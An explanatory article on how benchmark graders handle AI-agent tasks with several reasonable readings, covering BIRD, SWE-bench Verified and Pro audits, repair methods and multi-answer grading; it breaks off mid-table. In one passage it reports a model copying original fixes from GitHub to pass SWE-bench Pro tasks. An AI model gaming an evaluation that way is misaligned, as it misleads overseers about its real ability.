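# Scoring AI agents fairly when a task has several reasonable readings

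## How one task can have several readings and only one accepted answer

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a database. Developers and researchers compare agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method for deciding whether the agent passed each one. The usual score is the share of tasks passed, so it is only as reliable as the individual verdicts. A verdict can be wrong because instructions written in ordinary language often have more than one reasonable reading, while the program that checks the result usually accepts only one. An agent can therefore follow a reasonable reading, make no mistakes, and still fail. People who build and audit benchmarks disagree about what should count as correct in such cases.

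### The parts of a benchmark

A task for an AI agent typically consists of an instruction, an environment, a grader and a reference answer. Terminal-Bench, for example, is a benchmark of command-line work such as compiling code and configuring systems. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each of its tasks has an instruction in plain language, a container (a sealed-off computer system in which the agent works), a suite of tests that checks the result, and an "oracle" solution that demonstrates one valid approach.

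The grader is whatever decides pass or fail. It may be a set of hidden tests, a stored answer, a check on the state of a database, a language model acting as judge, or a person. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) recommends graders with fixed rules wherever they are adequate. It lists speed, low cost and reproducibility among the strengths of graders written as code, but warns that they can reject valid answers that don't have the expected form. Many graders check the result of the agent's work and ignore what the agent wrote about it. For example, when a flight-booking agent reports a successful booking, the grader should check whether the database contains a reservation.

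A reference answer can serve two purposes. In Terminal-Bench, it shows that the task is possible, and in principle the tests will pass any other solution with the right properties. Other graders compare the agent's output directly with the reference answer, so the answer writer's interpretation of the instruction determines what counts as correct.

### One run, from question to verdict

The grader for the BIRD benchmark compares outputs in this way. BIRD tests text-to-SQL, which means translating a question in everyday English into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The benchmark's website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, lists more than 12,700 pairs of questions and queries over 95 databases. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) class BIRD as an agent benchmark in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Many current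 systems work on it as agents, picking out the relevant tables, drafting a query, running it and correcting it.

Question 985 in BIRD's development set is about Formula 1 racing. The agent has to find which driver in the French Grand Prix "has the slowest time in the 3rd lap". According to the accompanying hint, the slowest time is the maximum of the time column. Jin and Zhu (2026) found several flaws in this example during an audit of BIRD, and they print the question with its reference query in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*.

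In a typical run, the agent receives the question, the hint and a description of the database. *PTD-SQL* (2024) gives an idea of that database by showing the layout of a Formula 1 database with the same table names. The lapTimes table has a row for every lap, with the lap number, the time and a numeric driver ID, but no name. The drivers table lists names under forename and surname, and the races table has a row for each race, with its name and year. The agent looks for races called French Grand Prix and finds several. It has to choose which to search, keep only the third laps, sort by time, take the slowest, and decide which column or columns to return before it submits a query.

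The grader runs the agent's query and the reference query on the same database and compares the results. *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes the rule in BIRD's official script, which passes a query if and only if it returns the same set of rows as the reference query. The order of the rows and the way the agent wrote the query don't matter. But if one query returns a driver's ID number and the other returns the same driver's surname, the rows don't match, and the agent gets no partial credit for finding the right driver.

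The reference query for question 985 collects the third laps of every race named French Grand Prix, sorts them by time and returns one driver ID. Its author chose to pool all the years and to return an ID, but the question specifies neither. Jin and Zhu point out that it is unclear whether the output should be the name or the ID, and that the question could refer to any single race or to all of them combined. A careful analyst might also give both name and ID, or one driver for each year, so there are at least six readings.

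| Which race? | What identifies the driver? | What the query returns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years pooled | ID | One row with one number | Pass |
| All years pooled | Name | One row of text | Fail |
| All years pooled | ID and name | One row with extra columns | Fail |
| One year, such as the latest | ID | One row with one number | Pass only if that year's slowest driver is also the slowest overall |
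| One year, such as the latest | Name | One row of text | Fail |
| Each year separately | ID or name | One row for each year | Fail |

Some of these readings are better than others. To answer for a single year, the agent has to supply a year that nobody mentioned, so pooling the years seems more natural (though a fan who uses the phrase on the Monday after the race means that race). The reference query's use of an ID looks odd, because most people who ask "who" want a name. An ID is also a reasonable answer, since it is unique and is the only identifier in the lap table, but it would be hard to call the name a mistake. Anthropic suggests that a good task is one where two experts in the field would independently reach the same pass or fail verdict. Two Formula 1 statisticians would be unlikely to fail the driver's name unless they had already seen the reference query.

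The second row of the table is the clearest case, because the agent found the right driver and the right lap but still failed. Answering with the name is a defensible reading, one that a competent person could reach from the instructions and everything the agent could inspect. The intended reading is what the task's author or user wanted, and here the only evidence of it is in a reference query that the agent never sees. Searching the database further would not have helped, because it contains both names and IDs but nothing to show which the author preferred. When a grader marks an acceptable result as a failure, the verdict is a false negative.

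Jin and Zhu repaired the question by adding that any year of the race counts and that the answer should be the driver's ID. Beskorovainyi notes that the BIRD team has since released its own revised development set. The wording discussed here is the one Jin and Zhu examined.

### Ambiguity and the faults that resemble it

Question 985 also has a different kind of flaw. The database stores lap times as text, and the reference query sorts them as text, one character at a time. A lap of eleven minutes, written "11:00", therefore ranks as faster than a lap of two minutes, written "2:00", because 1 comes before 2. The error did not change the answer on the original data, but it did once Jin and Zhu added an invented driver with an eleven-minute third lap. This is an error because no interpretation of the question makes an eleven-minute lap the faster one, but on a scoresheet it would look the same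 as ambiguity. So would two other faults, and each of these problems needs a different remedy.

A task is ambiguous when its instructions support two or more complete readings that lead to different results. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that work from incomplete instructions, defines "semantic ambiguity" in much the same way. Question 1175 in BIRD, for example, concerns the "Doctor's diagnosis". Two tables in the medical database, one for examinations and one for patients, have a diagnosis column, and neither the question nor its hint specifies which to use.

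A task is underspecified when its instructions leave out information the agent needs to reach the accepted result. *LHAW* gives the example "Use the latest dataset", with no indication of which dataset or where to find it. Anthropic describes another case from an audit of Terminal-Bench. If a task asks for a script without giving a file path, but the tests check for it at one particular path, an agent can write a working script and still fail.

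In a contradiction, two parts of the task conflict. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found tasks in one of its benchmarks that clearly told agents to optimise until they reached a stated score, but the grading required them to exceed it. According to Anthropic, this penalised models such as Claude for following the instructions and gave better scores to models that ignored the stated goal.

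Lastly, the grader may be wrong. The grading in CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce published research, penalised the answer "96.12" because the stored value began 96.124991. Jin and Zhu found another case in Spider 2.0-Snow, another text-to-SQL benchmark. The question is about the weather around latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf. The reference query swaps the two numbers and searches north-western Ukraine instead, so an agent that searched the correct location would fail.

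The line between ambiguity and underspecification is blurry, and Jin and Zhu put several possible interpretations and unclear output formats in one category. The missing year in question 985 could count as either. A rough test is whether the agent could list all the possible readings. It could for question 985, since there have been a limited number of French Grands Prix and there are only a few ways to identify a driver, but it could not for the missing file path, which has endless possibilities. This matters in practice because a grader can store a short list of accepted answers but not an endless one.

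### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues offer a vocabulary for what goes wrong in these cases. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of checks for people who build or use benchmarks, rests on two conditions. Task validity holds when a task is solvable if and only if the agent has the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity holds when the verdict truly shows whether the agent succeeded. Both are equivalences, and together they form a chain:

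target ability ⇔ task success ⇔ positive verdict

The link between ability and success can fail in either direction, and so can the link between success and the verdict. Some airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service work, are deliberately impossible, and an agent that does nothing passes them. That agent passes 38% of the airline tasks without knowing any ticketing rules, so it succeeds without ability. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, a wrong repair can pass an incomplete set of tests, so the agent gets a positive verdict without success. Both faults raise scores, but rejecting a defensible reading lowers them, because the benchmark then fails an agent that has the ability.

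The verdict on question 985 does not track SQL ability, but whether the task or the grading is at fault depends on what "task success" means, which is itself in dispute. If success means correctly answering the question as written, the agent that returned the driver's name succeeded and the grader failed it, so the benchmark violates outcome validity. If success means producing what the question's author had in mind, the agent did not succeed and the verdict is accurate. But even an agent with a complete command of SQL would have no reliable way to succeed, so the benchmark violates task validity.

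One check on task validity in UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* reads "Each task is verified to be solvable". Zhu and colleagues gave BIRD no point for it because nobody had fully verified the ambiguity of its queries, so they evidently regard the problem as one of task validity. Two of the checks on outcome validity would fit question 985 just as well. One requires the stored truth to include every state that a successful agent could reach, and the other requires the task description to specify the answer format. Zhu and colleagues wrote these two checks for other types of task and did not score BIRD on them. They treat a departure from a format the user has specified as a true failure, so the name would have been wrong if question 985 had asked for an ID.

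Someone could still argue that neither condition fails, because the target ability includes working out what the person asking wanted. This argument is weak for question 985, since nothing in the question or the database suggests that the person wanted an ID. It is stronger when a convention or something in the environment favours one reading.

People give four main answers to what should count as correct. The first is that benchmark designers should rewrite an ambiguous task until it has a single reading, or remove it, before counting any results. The second is that the grader should pass every defensible reading, so the driver's name and the driver's ID would both be correct. The third demands more of the agent and accepts only the intended reading, because finding it from context is part of the job. The fourth is to let the agent ask the user, and to score it on whether it asked when it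 needed to and what it did with the reply.

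## The view that ambiguous tasks should be repaired or removed

Supporters of repair argue that failing a task should show that the agent lacks some ability. An agent that fails question 985 because it returned the driver's name has only guessed differently from the question's author. A pass is also weak evidence, because the agent may have guessed well or memorised a published solution. On this view, such a task measures nothing and should not count towards a score.

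Bercovich (2026) proposes a demanding version of the standard in *Good Benchmarks*, an essay drawing on conversations with Terminal-Bench contributors. A task is well specified if, when two experts read its description and each write a program to check the results, any solution that passes one program would also pass the other. Question 985 would fail this test. Bercovich still wants hard tasks, but with difficulty that is "intrinsic, not a missing fact", and complains about authors who start with a prompt that works and delete words until the models fail. Putting the disputed fact back into the prompt is a simple way to catch this. If the task goes from very hard to very easy, it was testing whether the agent knew that fact.

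### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented cases come from SWE-bench, a benchmark that appeared in 2023. Each task starts from a real issue (a bug report or a request for a change) on the code-hosting site GitHub, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a change to the code, called a patch. The patch must then pass a set of tests that the agent never sees, taken from the pull request, the package of changes the project's developers used to resolve the issue. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while the rest check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

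The developers wrote those tests to check their own fix and had no reason to allow for anyone else's. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. According to *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a paper about a later coding benchmark, the engineers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for underspecified problem statements and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* also describes environments so hard to set up that tests could fail whatever the agent wrote. OpenAI repaired the benchmark by removing tasks, and released the 500 it kept as SWE-bench Verified.

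By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these tasks.

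In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too narrow. They required details of one implementation and so rejected other patches that worked. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked for functions that the description didn't specify. Another 5.1% had various other faults.

The task pylint-4551 has a narrow test. In its issue, a user complains that pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, ignores type hints, which indicate what kind of value a variable holds. The user would like the diagram to show something like "a : String". The developers' fix included a new helper function, `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name. The issue doesn't mention that name, and the agent couldn't have found it in the existing code because the function didn't exist yet. If an agent makes pyreverse read type hints correctly but calls its function something else, or needs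 no such function, the import fails and the tests stop before they check any diagrams.

The tests for the task sympy-18199 are too broad. The function `nthroot_mod` in SymPy, a mathematics library, is meant to find numbers x such that xⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. When a is divisible by p, x = 0 is a solution, but the function missed it. The task describes only this bug, but the original pull request fixed three separate issues with the function, and its tests cover all three. OpenAI saw models fix the missing root as asked and then fail the tests for the other two issues, which the task didn't mention.

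Both tasks are underspecified rather than ambiguous in the strict sense, since no reading of the pylint issue would include the name `get_annotation`. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because of these faults and partly because models could recite some of the original fixes from memory. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI picked because a strong model kept failing them, and unfair tasks are overrepresented in such a group. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. That share is a minimum because the engineers did not examine the other 362 tasks, where an agent could have passed a faulty task by a lucky guess.

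### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks from 11 projects, with longer changes, often across several files. Its makers had tried to prevent its predecessor's faults. According to *SWE-Bench Pro*, their paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, a professional engineer reviewed every problem, clarified the description, removed ambiguous tests and confirmed that the problem was solvable. Scale AI likewise promises on its *SWE-Bench Pro* page that each task has enough added context to be resolvable.

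The first warning came a day after OpenAI's recommendation, in a LessWrong post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*. The post reports an audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude, which found that many of the tests barely checked the function in question. One task asks for a way to register on a website with only an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address. The tests for another task are wrong because the benchmark copied them from a version of the project with a bug in it. They require the program to treat the statement that 3 "is not one of" the numbers 5, 3.14159 and 4 as false.

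OpenAI's own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, followed in July 2026. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents explored each project's code and ran its tests, which helped them distinguish ambiguities that nearby code would settle from requirements nobody could infer. A researcher made the final judgement, and this review found 200 tasks broken. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and formed their own opinions before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

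It also renamed narrow tests "overly strict tests" and wide tests "underspecified prompts". The second name places the fault for the same mismatch in the instructions instead of the tests. OpenAI added categories for misleading prompts and for low-coverage tests that let incomplete work pass. In one task with a misleading prompt, the agent has to write out entries from a table of contents. The prompt specifies the spacing down to the character and gives an example that begins with one space, but the hidden tests expect two, so an agent that copies the example exactly fails.

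The figures for SWE-bench Pro, unlike the 59.4%, are shares of the whole benchmark, although the 445 tasks that the filter let through were not closely reviewed. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) estimated how common one kind of fault is across both benchmarks by having two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, compare every task's instructions with its tests. It counted a task as overspecified when both models judged that the tests would reject some reasonable, correct fix.

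| Review | Tasks in the benchmark | Tasks examined closely | Judged faulty | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Verified | 500 | 138 | About 82 | At least 16% |
| Aggarwal and Hu, Verified | 500 | 500 | 117 | 23% |
| OpenAI, Pro, agent review | 731 | 286 | 200 | 27% |
| OpenAI, Pro, engineers | 731 | 286 | 249 | 34% |
| Aggarwal and Hu, Pro | 731 | 731 | 258 | 35% |

The two models caught 89% of the tasks already known to be overspecified and wrongly flagged 4% of those known to be sound. If those rates held for all of SWE-bench Verified, the misses and false alarms would roughly cancel out. But the known tasks were clear cases, and nobody has measured how well the two models do on borderline ones.

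### How a model can pass 80% of a benchmark when 30% of it is broken

When Scale AI launched SWE-bench Pro, the best model, GPT-5, solved 23.3% of the tasks. Eight months later, the top score on the public tasks was 80.3%. If 30% of those tasks were broken in a way that made them impossible to solve, no model could score above 70%.

Some defects make a task easier, which explains how a model can pass more tasks than are sound. A score of 80.3% is 587 tasks. The agent review counted 531 sound tasks, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The same review put 30 tasks in the low-coverage category, where an incomplete patch can pass. By the engineers' count, the model must have passed at least 105 broken tasks, and they named low coverage as the main fault in about 69. Lenient tests therefore account for a good part of the surplus, but apparently not all of it.

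The model must have passed some of the unfair tests as well. An agent can make the same arbitrary choice as the developers, by luck or because programmers tend to choose alike, or it can remember the original fix. Aggarwal and Hu found that the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved 31% of the overspecified tasks on average, against 88% of the others, so unfair tests make a task much harder but not impossible. Agents can also look the answer up. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model copied the original solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of them. That may not have been the run behind the 80.3%, but it shows how far a score can rise for reasons unrelated to the quality of the tests.

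Another audit measured errors in both directions. Datacurve, a company that makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, reports that SWE-bench Pro's graders have error rates of 8% for false positives (wrong work that passes) and 25% for false negatives (correct work that fails). VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, from May 2026, gives slightly different rates of 8.5% and 24% and describes the method in more detail. Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random, ran 10 configurations of leading models three times on each, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. Drawing tasks at random avoids the selection in OpenAI's first audit, but 30 tasks is a small sample, the verdicts depend on the judge, and Datacurve had a product to promote. Its false-negative rate also isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 30%, because it counts solutions rather than tasks, and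 a strict test may reject only some of the correct solutions to a task.

### Rewriting the prompt, loosening the tests or dropping the task

Benchmark maintainers could repair pylint-4551 by adding the name `get_annotation` to the instructions or by changing the tests to check only the finished diagram, or they could remove the task. Maintainers have tried all three approaches on a large scale and disagree about which to prefer.

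Dan and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, rewrote prompts for a new version of SWE-bench Pro, released in October 2026. They repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. They count a task as valid only if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. Under their rule for repairs, if a hidden test checks behaviour that the original fix added, the instruction must state the behaviour, but not how the fix achieved it. They didn't alter tests to suit an instruction, because they held that a weaker test changes what the benchmark measures. When the tests were at fault, they usually discarded the task.

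One repaired task, from a security scanner called vuls, involves listing the applications installed on a Mac. When the program can't read an application's name, it needs a fallback. Two agent configurations used the application's folder name and reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". The original instruction said to preserve names exactly and trim only whitespace, while the new one says to use the folder name without the extension. No configuration had solved the task before the repair, but all five systems in the comparison solved it afterwards.

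To check a rewritten prompt, Dan and colleagues gave it to a second engineer who had seen neither the old task nor the original fix. They went ahead with the repair only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. This is a good check that the prompt now contains enough information, though one engineer's success doesn't prove that every valid solution would pass. It is also labor-intensive, as 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the work.

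They repaired or removed 480 tasks, or 66% of the benchmark, compared with OpenAI's 30%. But about half of those tasks had defects in the grading setup or the software environment, such as scripts that ran far more tests than necessary. Another 141 had unstated requirements and 15 had prompts that contradicted the tests, together about 21% of the benchmark.

On the repaired set, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, and the weakest system in the comparison, Claude Haiku 5.5, solved 87.2%. These models are newer than those in the original SWE-bench Pro results, so the repairs explain only part of the rise. Among 27 tasks with repaired instructions, Dan and colleagues found 18 that every earlier configuration had failed. All the leading systems now solve 15 of them.

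Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests instead. One of their examples, django-16667, asks for a date-selection form that doesn't crash when someone enters an enormous year. The hidden test requires the form to return exactly the text "0-0-0", which the issue doesn't mention. They had Claude Opus 5.5 relax such requirements in the overspecified tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and kept a new test only if it still failed on the unrepaired code and accepted both the original fix and the patches that had passed before. They regraded 2,186 patches that the old tests had rejected, and 61% passed.

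Some of those patches may deserve to fail. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that nobody had flagged, 29% of the rejected patches also passed the loosened versions. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of them, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. In another task, the loosened test would accept any absolute path ending in "pylint", including wrong ones such as `/tmp/pylint`. Their checks can catch a test that is still too strict, but not one that has become too loose. Bercovich would allow either repair, but thinks tightening the instruction is usually simpler "because verifiers are the hard part".

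Removing ambiguous tasks requires no new prompts or tests, but it changes the mix of tasks that remain. Aggarwal and Hu's two models flagged 85% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that no top submission had solved, but only 5% of those that nearly all top submissions had solved. Removing the flagged tasks would therefore remove most of the tasks that still looked difficult. A defender of repair can reply that the difficulty was never real. That is probably right for many of these tasks, though Aggarwal and Hu also found that harder tasks are flagged more often.

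Scores from before and after any repair aren't comparable, and Dan and colleagues advise maintainers to number their versions and release every grade. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published the findings of both audits without its labels for individual tasks, so outsiders can't recompute old scores excluding the broken tasks. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard include a second score on any cleaner subset and an audit trail that lists what reviewers removed and which unstated details the tests require.

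### Catching false negatives before release

It would take less work to find these faults before anyone publishes a score than after. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes such checks for a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim across email, a bank's website and a company portal. A coding agent first writes tests of the scoring rules. Two people then complete the task and check that the instruction and the environment contain enough to solve it. Finally, several leading agents attempt it, and their runs reveal routes to the goal that the task's author hadn't foreseen.

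The team looks for graders that accept wrong answers or reject good ones. A grader that checks only the stops on a walking route would also accept a driving route, while a rigid grader might reject good work over a harmless formatting difference. When the range of valid outputs is limited, the team allows approximate matches or uses a model as judge within set bounds. When the range is open-ended, the team tightens the instruction or removes the task.

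Bercovich puts most weight on reading failed runs. If several agents arrive at the same wrong answer, that answer may reflect a fair reading that the grader rejects. A task author can also temporarily add hints to the prompt, even naming the method, to see whether a well-guided agent passes. If it still fails, the grader is probably at fault. Task authors tend to suspect the agent first. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which presents a set of tasks about reviving old software, reports 28 defects in its own graders. Of these, 24 were false negatives, and the team had initially blamed the model for 27 of the 28.

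Strong agents are useful for finding faulty tasks because they get far enough to encounter the faults. Dan and colleagues had a language model compare each prompt with its tests, then had another examine failed runs by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The second check found 39 tasks that the first had missed. This helps explain how faults got past the engineers who screened SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Even if reviewers find no faults in a benchmark, it may need repair again once better agents reach parts of it that earlier agents did not.

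Task writers can also start from material that already settles the details. The tasks in *Multi-step SWE* use sources such as the official test suite for the programming language Lua, and reviewers confirm that every tested behaviour either appears in the instruction or follows from the source. This works well for software with a published standard, but much ordinary work has no such standard.

### What a repaired prompt gives away

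The main objection to repair is that a prompt can become so complete that it leaves the agent nothing to notice. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, makes this complaint about most coding benchmarks. Cognition says that models have become very good at following long, careful specifications but that, in its experience, they still struggle with what users leave unsaid. Its example is a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task to speed up part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The prompt warns the agent that Python treats 1 and True as equal, lists the features it can ignore, and describes both hidden checks, including a required speed-up of 5,000 times. A programmer given the same job by a colleague would have to think of some of this alone.

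Overlong prompts can also give away the solution. SWE-bench Pro gave each task a requirements section, meant to make strict tests fair. The LessWrong audit found that these sections often described details of the original fix that no test checked. Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 22 tasks whose instructions revealed too much, including one whose instructions specified which block of code to change.

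Supporters of repair can also object to overly detailed prompts. Bercovich does, and expects authors to leave out what any experienced engineer would understand. A language model reviewing tasks once flagged an instruction as insufficient because a test assumed that a person was less than three metres tall, which is the kind of detail an author doesn't need to state. When an author defends an omission as standard practice in the field, Bercovich requires an authoritative source.

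The other reply is that noticing can be tested separately. FrontierCode 2.0 includes what Cognition calls thoroughness criteria, which are conditions that the prompt doesn't state but that an agent can be expected to infer from the prompt and the code. For example, when the prompt reports a bug in one part of a program, a thorough agent also finds and fixes the same bug in a neighbouring part. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% on FrontierCode 2.0, against 96.9% on the repaired SWE-bench Pro. Failures to notice can't explain the whole gap, because FrontierCode also grades code design and uses a different scoring method.

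*OSWorld 2.0* uses labels to distinguish such skills. Of its 108 tasks, 43 require the agent to find information that the instruction leaves out, such as an employee's details in an earlier expense report. Six require it to ask a simulated user, a program that acts as the person who set the task. An agent can fail a long task for many reasons, which a pass rate doesn't distinguish, so XLANG Lab also examined individual runs to see whether the agent had coped with the difficulty in question, failed because of it or never reached it.

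Separate tests of whether an agent notices unstated requirements still have to be fair. An agent can find the second copy of a bug by reading the code, but it could not have found the name `get_annotation` that way. Many unstated requirements fall between these two cases, so someone has to decide which ones an agent could reasonably have inferred. Cognition leaves that decision to maintainers of the projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task.

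## The view that every defensible reading should pass

Benchmark designers can leave an ambiguous instruction as an ordinary user might write it and change the grader to accept any of several acceptable results, instead of rewriting or removing the task.

The argument for passing every defensible reading is that real requests look like question 985, the French Grand Prix example, and a competent colleague who gave a sensible reading of one would be surprised to be marked wrong. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) lists 44 ambiguous cases from BIRD in which a model's query and the stored query interpreted the question differently. For "Fresno schools", the stored query searches Fresno County, while the model's query searched the city of Fresno. In another case, the model's query returned a lap time in readable form, while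 the stored query returned it in milliseconds. Neither difference seems to show that the model lacked an ability.

Graders also tend to be too strict. For *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a paper on building coding benchmarks automatically, three engineers reviewed 58 verdicts and judged five wrong. In all five, the grader had failed an agent over details the task never specified. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a similar pattern in OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. Every pass the annotators checked was sound, but they found about 35 false negatives in runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, some caused by incomplete lists of valid outputs. In one task, the agent has to name a photo after the mountain in it, Mount Hua, which people also write as Huashan or Hua Shan. These figures support a looser grader, but they don't measure how much bad work it would let through.

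*Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (2026) gives a reason to pass valid alternatives, but not to treat them all as equal to the stored answer. In that paper, language models compared generated queries with human-written ones without knowing which was which. On 95 open-ended questions, they rated the generated query adequate or better in 46% of cases, and its average score was slightly higher (9.00 against 8.85 out of 10). In direct comparisons, however, they preferred the human query 61% of the time.

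### Lists, behavioural tests and rubrics

The simplest way to accept several answers is multi-reference matching. The benchmark stores a set V of valid results, and the grader compares the agent's output with each one:

score = 1 if the output equals any member of V, otherwise 0

Rahman and Pokharel (2026), in *Rethinking Structured Generation*, tried accepting several reference answers with LLaMA-2-13B, an old model. The plain model's score rose from 62.5% to 66.1% on text-to-SQL and from 48.3% to 52.7% on a task that turns requests into charts. The SQL gain is weak evidence about ambiguity, because Rahman and Pokharel counted queries as valid alternatives when the queries returned the same result. Such queries express the same reading in different SQL, and BIRD's grader would already pass them.

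Their argument about training is more interesting. If a model learns from a single reference, training treats every other answer as wrong and lowers its score. The drop is proportional to the probability the model gives that answer, so the scores of the most likely valid alternatives fall most. Rahman and Pokharel avoid this by rewarding the total probability of all valid answers.

*ARCS* (2026), another text-to-SQL paper, shows how to build V when the readings really differ. Annotators mark each ambiguous point in a question, list its possible readings, and write a query for every combination of readings. Where the possibilities are unlimited, they put a variable in the query.

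For question 985, an annotator could mark two points as ambiguous: which races to search (all years pooled, each year separately, or one year) and what to return (ID, name or both). That makes nine queries, three of them with a blank for the year. The annotator could repeat the original mistake of sorting lap times as text in any of the nine. If the grader accepts any year, the slowest third-lap driver from any French Grand Prix passes, and a faulty query could return one of those drivers by accident. To grade the single-year reading fairly, the grader would have to know which year the agent meant.

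Behavioural tests check what a result does and ignore how the agent produced it. Bercovich asks why a test should check that Pandas, a data library, is installed when the task doesn't require it. *CodeMidas* (2026), a paper on turning existing code into training tasks, describes a procedure for writing behavioural tests. An agent runs a reference copy of the program and records what it does. The test requires an exact result only where the task specifies one. Otherwise it checks only the stated constraints, so it might require a certain type of error but allow any wording. An agent then reviews every check and removes requirements about exact wording, incidental order or internal structure. These rules would have excluded the `get_annotation` requirement in pylint-4551.

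A behavioural test for question 985 would look up whatever the agent returned in the drivers table and check that it leads to the right person. The name, the ID, or both would pass. But the test would still have to specify which races count, because a different year can mean a different driver. Behavioural tests work well when answers differ only in form, but they deal poorly with differences in meaning.

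Scoring the effects of an agent's actions can still fail good runs. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use online tools, scores these effects and ignores the agent's final answer, partly because only 79% of the reference answers were fully correct. Annotators who reviewed 750 results agreed with about 95% of the passes but only 74% of the verdicts overall, so most of the errors were good runs marked as failures.

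When a task is graded with a rubric, a person or a model decides whether the agent passes. In *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks for agents, each rubric is a list of short true-or-false statements, and the agent must satisfy all of them. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, opens the files that the agent changed and grades one statement at a time. It never sees the reference answer, so it can't mark an agent down for departing from it. However, if the judge finds a statement ambiguous, the run doesn't pass, so a vague rubric counts against the agent.

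A rubric for question 985 might require the agent to identify one driver clearly, to be correct that this driver had the slowest third lap in the races it searched, and to state which races those were. This covers the pooled and single-year readings without listing nine queries, but the verdict now depends on the judge. Badshah and Sajjad (2025), in *DAFE*, give some evidence that model judges can be trusted. They had two models judge answers to factual questions, given a reference answer, and brought in a third when the two disagreed. Agreement with human judges, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, against 0.28 to 0.61 for text matching. Their judges were old models such as GPT-3.5-turbo, so newer ones may do better, but the questions were also much easier to judge than a long agent run.

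### Answers paired with their interpretations

All these graders score a single answer and have to infer which reading it follows. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a model to give several answers, each with the interpretation behind it. For example, if someone asks a film database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the model should return one query that applies the budget to both genres and another that applies it only to thrillers, each labelled with its interpretation.

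They started from Qwen3 4B Instruct, a small open model, and used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and training favours those that earn a higher reward. The model first reasons about possible ambiguities and then writes up to five pairs of interpretation and answer. A program matches its answers one-to-one with the known valid answers, so repeating an answer earns nothing extra. The reward depends on the question:

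- ambiguous question: recall = matched answers ÷ valid answers
- clear question: precision = matched answers ÷ answers given

Recall rewards the model for finding every valid answer, and precision penalises it for inventing alternatives when only one answer is valid. The reward does not depend on the interpretations, so the training data needs only sets of valid answers. Ambiguous questions are the minority in both datasets, so Saparina and Lapata repeated them until they outnumbered the clear ones three to one. Without this step, the model learned to give a single answer almost every time.

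In the table, "Before" refers to the same model given only a prompt that asked for multiple interpretations. The Ambrosia dataset contains database questions, and the grader can check the answers by running the queries. Abg-CoQA contains questions about text passages, such as "What other state ruled it?" after a history of Silesia that mentions several rulers. A language model judged those answers.

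| | Ambrosia | Abg-CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions with every valid answer found, before training | 3.8% | 45.5% |
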